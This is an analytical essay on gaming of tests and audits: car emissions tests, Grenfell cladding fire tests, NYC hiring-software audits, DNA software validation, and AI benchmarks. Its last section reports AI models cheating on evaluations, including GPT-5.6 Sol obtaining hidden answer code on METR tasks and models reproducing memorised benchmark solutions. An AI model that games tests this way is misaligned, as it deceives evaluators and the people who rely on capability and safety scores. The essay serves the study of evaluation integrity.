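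These methods became more valuable once the EU limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee compared official fuel figures with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought on company cards. Drivers had no reason to distort these records for a regulator, and the fuel a car burns per kilometre determines its carbon dioxide emissions. The gap between the two sets of figures grew sharply after the policy began. The ICCT found a similar trend across several countries, with the gap rising from about 8 per cent in 2001 to 39 per cent in 2017.

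Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers probably gained from this gaming. Suppose, using invented figures, that a maker has to reduce a car's official consumption from 6 to 5 litres per 100 kilometres. Better engineering would add €3,000 to the price and save 1,500 litres over 150,000 kilometres, worth €2,250 at €1.50 a litre, so the buyer would be €750 worse off. Preparing the test car would add €50 to the price and save no fuel, so the buyer would be only €50 worse off.

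False figures lead some people to choose the wrong car, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers usually gained more from lower prices than they lost from bad information. This result depends on carmakers passing their savings on to buyers. The cars also emit more carbon dioxide than their ratings suggest, which harms the climate.

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and later required new cars to record their own fuel use. In a 2024 report on cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol cars emitted 23.7 per cent more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and diesels 18.1 per cent more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, largely because owners charged them much less often than was assumed in the official calculation.

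### The English diesel cases

Courts disagree about which tuning is lawful. In England and Wales, about 1.6 million people sued several carmakers, claiming that their diesels contained banned "defeat devices". The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of its judgment of 10 July, defines these narrowly. A defeat device must sense something about the test, and its purpose must be to make the pollution controls work better during the test than on the road. Showing that the controls were less effective outside the test was not enough. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road.

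The EU's Court of Justice defines defeat devices more broadly. In 2022, it held that Volkswagen software was a defeat device because it fully reduced nitrogen oxides only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The laboratory test fell within this range, but the court found that the range did not represent normal driving in Europe, where it is often colder. Under the English definition, such a range is not unlawful merely because it includes the laboratory's temperature. The claimants would have to show that its purpose was to treat the test differently.

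Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that the judge found breaches in only three of 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. Under a broader definition of "defeat device", the High Court would have found such devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, though most of the allegations would still have failed. Cockerill (2026) remarks in the full judgment that the legislation defines the term "less than helpfully".

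According to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026), Mercedes disagreed with the finding against it, and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, maintained that all its vehicles complied. The judge found that the Mercedes device, which affected coolant temperature, did not make the pollution controls less effective. That finding may help Mercedes on damages. Mercedes argues that motorists suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

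The litigation remains unresolved in late 2026. The High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The High Court also scheduled a trial on damages to begin in October. The carmakers want more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and the claimants have warned that their insurance might not cover it (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

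The English definition separates deliberate test recognition from ordinary engineering, which is reasonable when a court is deciding whether a firm broke the law. It is much less useful for controlling pollution, since two cars can pollute equally on a winter morning whatever their designers intended. The High Court also found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate how much one software setting added to a car's emissions. An inspector applying an on-road limit does not need to isolate that amount, because the limit covers everything that leaves the exhaust.

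### A fire test on a whole wall

Grenfell Tower burned on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower with insulation and an outer layer of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in its first report that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. In its second report, published in September 2024, the inquiry examined how manufacturers had tested and marketed their products. It blamed "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers, as Cuffe noted in Inside Housing, but also criticised the government, the landlord and the bodies that certified the products.

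English guidance gave builders two main options for insulating buildings over 18 metres. They could use insulation that hardly burns, or show that the complete wall had passed a large fire test called BS 8414. The laboratory builds a corner of wall at least eight metres high, with all the layers of the real one. A stack of timber burns in an opening at the bottom to simulate a fire bursting out of a flat's window. Instruments record the temperature at two heights, the upper one five metres above the opening. The wall fails if the temperature at the upper height stays more than 600 degrees above its starting level for at least 30 seconds within 15 minutes of the fire reaching the lower instruments.

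The result applies only to the wall the laboratory built. Insulation that survives behind thick cement panels may burn behind panels that melt, and a wider gap between the layers can let flames climb faster. Strictly, only a complete wall can pass BS 8414, not an insulation product by itself. There are too many possible walls to test them all, since ten kinds of insulation, ten panels and five designs of fire barrier would already make 500 combinations. Makers had a strong commercial reason to present one result as covering many walls.

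### Celotex

Celotex made RS5000, the foam board used for most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. According to The Independent, the company wanted to enter a market that Kingspan dominated. A wall containing the foam failed the large-scale fire test early in 2014, but another wall that Celotex tested in May passed.

The second wall contained two sets of fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical places. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* says the test report left them out, and that the inquiry found the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), "complicit" in the deception. Anyone who followed the test report would have built a wall that BRE had not tested.

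Celotex then marketed RS5000 as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres and mentioned the limits of the result only in small print. The tested wall had an outer layer of cement panels, so even a pass obtained honestly would not have been evidence about the panels on Grenfell Tower.

In its reply to the report, Celotex said that tests it commissioned after the fire showed that the wall it had described and marketed met the standard. If so, RS5000 could have passed without the hidden boards, which would reduce the danger of walls built exactly as described. But Celotex did not know this in 2014, and the later tests do not explain why the test report omitted the boards. The company also pointed out that construction professionals had chosen the materials for the tower. Celotex says on its website that it has reviewed its quality management and marketing since the fire.

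### Kingspan

Kingspan's insulation board, K15, was part of a wall that passed the BS 8414 fire test in 2005. The inquiry found that the wall's parts were not representative of a typical building. Kingspan nevertheless relied on the result for too long, claiming that K15 was suitable for tall buildings in general.

In 2006, Kingspan changed the composition of K15 but kept using the 2005 test result without disclosing the change. The tested specimen therefore no longer matched even the insulation being sold. Walls with the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan kept selling it. The firm withdrew the 2005 test report only in October 2020, while the inquiry was under way.

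Kingspan has acknowledged "wholly unacceptable" failings in part of its British insulation business but says they did not cause the Grenfell fire, and the evidence largely supports this. K15 made up only a small part of the tower's insulation. In government tests after the fire, walls with polyethylene-core panels failed in less than nine minutes whether the insulation behind them was foam or non-combustible stone wool. This evidence does not show whether K15 was safe on the many other buildings where builders had relied on Kingspan's claim about it.

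### Arconic

Arconic made Grenfell Tower's outer panels, Reynobond 55 PE. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or buy them folded into trays, called cassettes, which hang from rails. Both forms had the same core, but the cassettes burned much more fiercely. Arconic knew this from tests in France in 2004 and 2005, and the inquiry found that the company deliberately concealed the danger from the market until after the fire.

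These tests measured how panels react to fire and were smaller in scale than BS 8414. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, issued a certificate for Reynobond in 2008 that relied on the better results. Arconic had not given the BBA the poor result for cassettes, so the certificate appeared to cover both forms of the panel. The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower used cassettes.

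Arconic's French subsidiary, which sold the panels, denies that it sold an unsafe product. It says that the panels were legal to sell in Britain and that it did not conceal information from certification bodies, customers or the public. A panel can be suitable for a low building and dangerous on a tower, but the company's defence would be stronger if customers had received the test results for the form of panel they were buying.

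### How certificates passed the results on

Architects choosing insulation seldom read a full fire-test report. A certificate is shorter and seems to come from a neutral source, so any limit left out of it will probably not reach the building site. The inquiry found that the BBA's incompetence helped Arconic's and Kingspan's dishonest strategies succeed. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, also issued misleading certificates for RS5000 and K15, so inspectors saw their own organisation's approval of products they were supposed to check.

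The certifiers and the laboratory also earned money from the manufacturers. Housing Today reports that the inquiry found BRE had sacrificed "rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests". Social auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but a false fire-test result could affect every building that used the product.

The inquiry's findings do not establish criminal guilt, and no criminal court has tested them yet. On 30 September 2026, the Metropolitan Police said they had given prosecutors full files on 54 people and 20 companies and organisations. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter and fraud, according to The Standard's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*. LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges, including manslaughter* reports that prosecutors have promised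 to decide on charges before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire.

### Different remedies for the two gaps

Volkswagen's test cars were the same as those it sold, but the cars behaved differently during tests. Cladding makers instead applied test results to products or walls that the laboratory had not examined. The table shows which of three remedies would probably have exposed each problem in time.

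| Case | Measure the product in ordinary use | Laboratory obtains the specimen independently | Maker discloses every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes | No | No |
| Fuel-test tuning | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Celotex | No | Yes, if it also builds the wall from the published description | Yes, the failed first test |
| Kingspan | No | Yes, if it repeats the test after each change | Yes, the tests of 2007 and 2008 |
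| Arconic | No | Yes, if it tests both forms | Yes, the cassette results |

A laboratory that bought a Volkswagen anonymously from a dealer would have got the same software and the same passing result. To detect the cheating, it had to change the test conditions, as West Virginia University did by driving on the road. Ordinary use reveals almost nothing about how cladding behaves in a fire, because cladding can stay on a building for decades without being exposed to one. The conditions of the large fire test can therefore stay fixed, but somebody independent has to choose the specimen and check that builders install what was tested.

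Disclosing every test result matters because a maker can repeat a test until the product passes. If a wall has a one-in-five chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A buyer who sees only that pass will greatly overrate the wall. AI developers can gain a similar advantage by trying several versions of a model and publishing only the best one's ranking. The inquiry recommended that makers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of a product, and that certificates include all the test results used to support them.

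Even with complete disclosure, someone must still judge whether an untested wall is similar enough to a tested one. England removed much of this judgement in December 2018, when it banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres. Like the spare exits NIST recommended after the Station nightclub fire, the ban gives some protection even if somebody misreads a certificate. The ban does not by itself deal with combustible walls already in place.

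## Audits of hiring software and forensic software

An employer in New York City can screen job applicants with unaudited software if the employer decides that the city's law on such software does not apply. Forensic laboratories in the United States test the software that interprets mixed DNA samples, but they can meet the testing standard and still leave important uses untested.

### Local Law 144

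New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year. It covers software that uses statistics or artificial intelligence to score, classify or recommend people, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets the second condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

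The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, the auditor also must not be an employee of the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor hires the auditor, just as polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors.

Before using the software, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and results for each group. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

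### The impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 30 and 50 per cent, and the first group's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

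Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules include a sample audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish this figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The ratio can also be unreliable for small groups, and the sample audit includes only 12 Asian women.

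For software that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference between groups in who gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

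The required calculation also leaves out:

- age, disability and pregnancy, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity;
- whether the score predicts how well somebody will do the job (software that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1);
- applicants whose sex or race is unknown, although the employer must publish how many there were;
- any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if the auditor chooses to exclude it;
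- the decisions people make later in the hiring process.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

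The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer that does not use covered software has nothing to publish, and one that sends its notices by email is also complying. Other employers may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided to withhold an audit. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 published audits would mean that 90 per cent of employers covered by this part of the law had complied with it if only 20 of the 391 used covered software, but only 6 per cent if 300 did.

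Employers can also avoid the law by changing how much weight they give the software's score. If a company weights the score at 40 per cent and two other criteria at 30 per cent each, the law applies because the score has the greatest weight. If the company reduces the score to 33 per cent and raises one of the others to 34, it no longer needs an audit, although the software may still reject many of the same people. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge the decision.

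Here the auditee removes the whole system from inspection, rather than neglecting an item the audit doesn't cover. This is closer to a trucker staying home during Roadcheck, except that the employer can keep using the software.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. At $1,500 a day, the fine for using one piece of software without an audit would be at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination claim. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it. They also said many products, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. Selective publication would explain the difference, but the researchers could not prove it.

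### What the published audits tested

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This need not contradict the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If low ratios were scattered at random at the earlier rate, about 40 per cent of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

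The published ratios can also be wrong because, in 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, and their ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

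Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28 per cent of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

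Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of the audit reports used it. In some cases, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores give every group a similar result on average, regardless of how the software treats real people.

An employer can also rely on an audit that combines data from several companies, provided that the employer contributes its own data or has never used the software. Combining data gives the auditor more applicants to study, but it can hide a problem at one employer. If a company with a ratio of 0.6 supplies 5 per cent of the applicants, the combined ratio could easily be above 0.8, and the company could publish that ratio as its own result. Auditors can also leave out some periods of historical data if they disclose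 the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. Even if half of these were lawful, the department would have missed most of the actual violations.

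The department relied on complaints, but applicants often cannot know that software has rejected them or whether the law covers that software. Those who did complain might not have reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75 per cent of the calls.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. Demonstrations could be particularly useful because an inspector could check how much weight an employer really gives a score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The additional staff could review published audits more carefully, but they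 would still need a way to find employers that have published nothing.

In December 2025, New York State explicitly recognised claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even when nobody intended to discriminate, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. This gives employers more reason both to fix biased software and to avoid publishing unfavourable audits.

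Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees when they use AI in employment decisions. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says the state's draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates such a decision. Under these rules, an employer could not avoid giving notice by reducing an AI score's weight in the decision from 40 to 33 per cent.

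### Software that interprets mixed DNA

A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed than if an unknown person had. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the ratio.

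Each laboratory has to carry out its own study, called an internal validation, before using the software in real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these studies with ASB 018, an American standard published in 2020. All five tested versions of STRmix, one of the two leading programs. The paper concludes that every study could count as meeting the standard under a generous reading of its vague requirements. Only Maryland's report claimed compliance, and three of the others were older than the standard. This suggests that laboratories could comply without changing much of what they already did.

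| What the standard requires | What some studies did | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the information that users enter | Palm Beach and Maryland used the true number of contributors when measuring errors | How often an analyst's wrong estimate leads to a wrong answer |
| Address accuracy | All five used samples from only one person | Simple two-person mixtures, which the standard considers suitable |
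| Include samples like those in real cases | Palm Beach and New York used mixtures with "varying" genetic overlap | Mixtures chosen specifically because they contained relatives' DNA |
| Address whether repeated runs agree | Maryland used one four-person sample | Other types of mixture |

The number of contributors is a serious omission. In one of New York's studies, analysts underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software's results then wrongly favored excluding some true contributors. A study that enters the correct number measures how the software performs with information that analysts often don't have. The standard allows this because it lists accuracy and user input as separate requirements, so a laboratory can address each without measuring how one affects the other.

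No study used the errors it found to define which samples the software should not analyse. Maryland reported that the software wrongly supported a person's involvement in up to 1.3 per cent of tests and wrongly opposed it in up to 16 per cent. It called this performance "as expected", but had not said in advance what error rate would be unacceptable. New York's report said that trained analysts would recognise and correct certain errors, but the study did not test this.

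Judges in two federal cases excluded results from forensic software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A defendant cannot argue this as easily if the laboratory never defined a range. In another case, the court treated compliance with standards, including ASB 018, as a reason to admit the evidence.

The findings warrant caution because the public repository that the researchers used held only five reports, although around 100 American laboratories may have validated STRmix. Laboratories may also have done tests they did not describe. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence, which gives them useful experience but also a professional interest in the dispute. An accreditation body might interpret the standard more strictly than the researchers did.

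### Whether a narrow audit is better than none

A narrow audit is cheap because the auditor needs only a few counts for each group. It can also reveal problems that outsiders would otherwise never see. More than half of the hiring audits collected by Gerchick and colleagues contained a ratio low enough to justify further investigation, and employers do not have to publish similar figures about human recruiters. Some vendors may also have improved their software before an audit, but the published reports cannot show how often this happened.

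Products have been harder to compare than they should be with a standard calculation. The city defines the impact ratio as a comparison with the most selected group, so it can never be above 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits included a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

The main objection is that people treat a narrow audit as a general assurance, as they did with social audits of garment factories. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not say how many applicants were in each group. Such claims are likely to mislead few job seekers, since trained students struggled to find the audits, but they may more easily mislead an employer choosing between products.

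The objection is stronger for DNA software, because a court may rely on a laboratory's compliance when deciding what evidence a jury can hear. Even these incomplete studies are better than none, since they revealed errors that a defence lawyer could use. But the standard could require laboratories to state which samples they intend to analyse, set an acceptable error rate, and then test analysts and software together on those samples. This would cost more than the present studies, though much of the extra work could use samples that laboratories already have.

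For hiring software, a central public register would help, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The city could also require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software, including how much weight it gives to any automated score. Employers could still lie, but inspectors could select statements at random and ask for a demonstration. This would let them investigate the hundreds of employers whose silence currently doesn't show whether they comply.

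## Test batteries for AI models

AI developers and outside evaluators test models on hundreds of tasks with known answers or automatic checks, much as forensic laboratories validate their software on DNA samples whose contributors they already know. They call such a test battery a *benchmark*. Developers use the results both to advertise a model and to judge how dangerous it is. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report published with that family of models, OpenAI treated all three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in improving AI itself.

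### From graded tasks to a claim

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test battery for programming, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each is a bug or request that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model receives the description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and that everything else still works. A model that passes all the tests on 300 problems scores 60 per cent.

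That figure measures how the model did on 500 old problems, as judged by the tests attached to them. To conclude that the model can handle 60 per cent of a company's programming work, a buyer has to assume that the tests catch bad work and that the company's problems are similar to those 500. The buyer also has to assume that the tested model is the one on sale, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

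METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, combines tasks of different lengths into a single figure called a *time horizon*. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply success declines with task length, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

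A few tasks can greatly affect a model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's battery took 16 hours or more. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an earlier stage, counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two more successes would have raised a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers were already training their models to do. The post does not accuse them of aiming at METR's chart, but a score can rise faster than general ability if developers and test writers happen to focus on the same kinds of work.

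### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests check whether code works, but rarely whether another programmer could understand and maintain it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined both in code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, wrote for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions in full and found that none was fit to add to the project as it stood.

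| Problem found in review | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked, but almost none about the rest. Four submissions are a very small sample, however. Even if half of all test-passing code were acceptable, all four would fail review about one time in 16. The code was also useful, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

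In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the reviewers were maintainers, who have the authority to accept code into a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them this time.

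METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68 per cent to account for how much reviewers disagree even about good work. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' automatic scores were 24 points higher than their scores from the maintainers.

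Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's code was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in that it passed more of the automatic tests, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of it. They rejected much of the additional passing code over its quality.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. METR found some evidence that automatic scores were improving faster than maintainers' acceptance, but it was weaker when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

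The newest model in that study dates from September 2025. For later models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two METR tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

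One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding answers a computer can check. Such checks are easy in mathematics and programming but hard for work such as choosing a research question. This resembles effort substitution, though the unchecked skills may also be improving, more slowly. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that batteries are also biased towards work that is easy to check, because their designers need tasks with a clear right answer. He cites records from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the batteries suggest. Those records come from the developers themselves, but these companies would have little reason to make their own models look worse.

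### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function with a name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that gave the function another name failed.

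That is about 82 of the 500 problems. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI found that its own model, one from Anthropic and one from Google could each reproduce parts of the original problems or solutions, which are public and had evidently been in their training data. A skilled model could therefore fail these flawed tests while one that remembered the answers passed.

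METR's maintainers had found much less of this kind of error. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a change for only one problem. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted rejected changes that were good enough to use. A change can be functionally correct and still too untidy for a maintainer to accept. METR's sample was also small and came from only three of the 12 projects.

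A test battery can easily be too strict in some places and too lenient in others. OpenAI's audit seems to contradict METR's main result because of the problems OpenAI chose. It examined problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find tests that were too strict. METR mostly examined changes that had passed, and found tests that were too lenient.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder battery, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the advice within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. Some task descriptions were misleading or left out necessary information.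 Engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70 per cent. The best model must have passed about a third of the broken tasks, through tests that checked too little, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already stopped using the battery because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

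Estimates of the share of bad tasks depend on who is judging. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole battery that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. Errors are also common in tests outside programming. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain mistakes, so a score much above 93 per cent should arouse suspicion.

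### Three scores for one model

An evaluator who catches a model cheating must decide what to do with the result. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer.

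| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the battery to measure |

None of the three is clearly right. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have just taken the quicker route. Counting it as a success treats finding a fault in the test as the skill the test was meant to measure. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, which is why the range extends to more than five years of full-time work.

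If METR detected all the cheating, the model's score without cheating would fall between the first and last estimates, apart from ordinary sampling error, but those estimates differ 24-fold. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both received the same instructions.

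### The version that goes to the test

Cladding makers applied fire-test results to products that the laboratory had not tested. An AI developer can similarly apply one version's results to another, because one name may cover many versions of a model. The main dispute about this concerned Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, the company that ran it, let developers test unreleased versions privately.

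Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large developers used private testing much more than others. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A developer could then publish the best version without disclosing the others. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points through chance alone.

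If all 27 versions are equally good, and luck in the voting typically moves a score up or down by ten points, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 20 points too high. That corresponds to winning only 53 votes in 100 against an equal opponent, but many models in the ranking were close enough for a 20-point difference to change their places.

LMArena replied that the versions differ in quality, so a developer that tests 27 and releases the best one has made a better product. It also pointed out that it lists only models the public can use and that every developer may test privately. Both sides have a point, since a high score among many versions is partly skill and partly luck. LMArena could separate the two by using one set of votes to choose the version and counting only new votes, cast after release, in its ranking. This would not fix the other inequality that Singh and colleagues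 found, which is that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Such data helps a developer learn what the site's voters like.

The Llama 4 dispute was simpler. Meta announced that its Maverick model had come second in the ranking, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version people could download, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. It denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect, and promised stricter rules. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in 2026 that the team had used different models for different tests to get better results.

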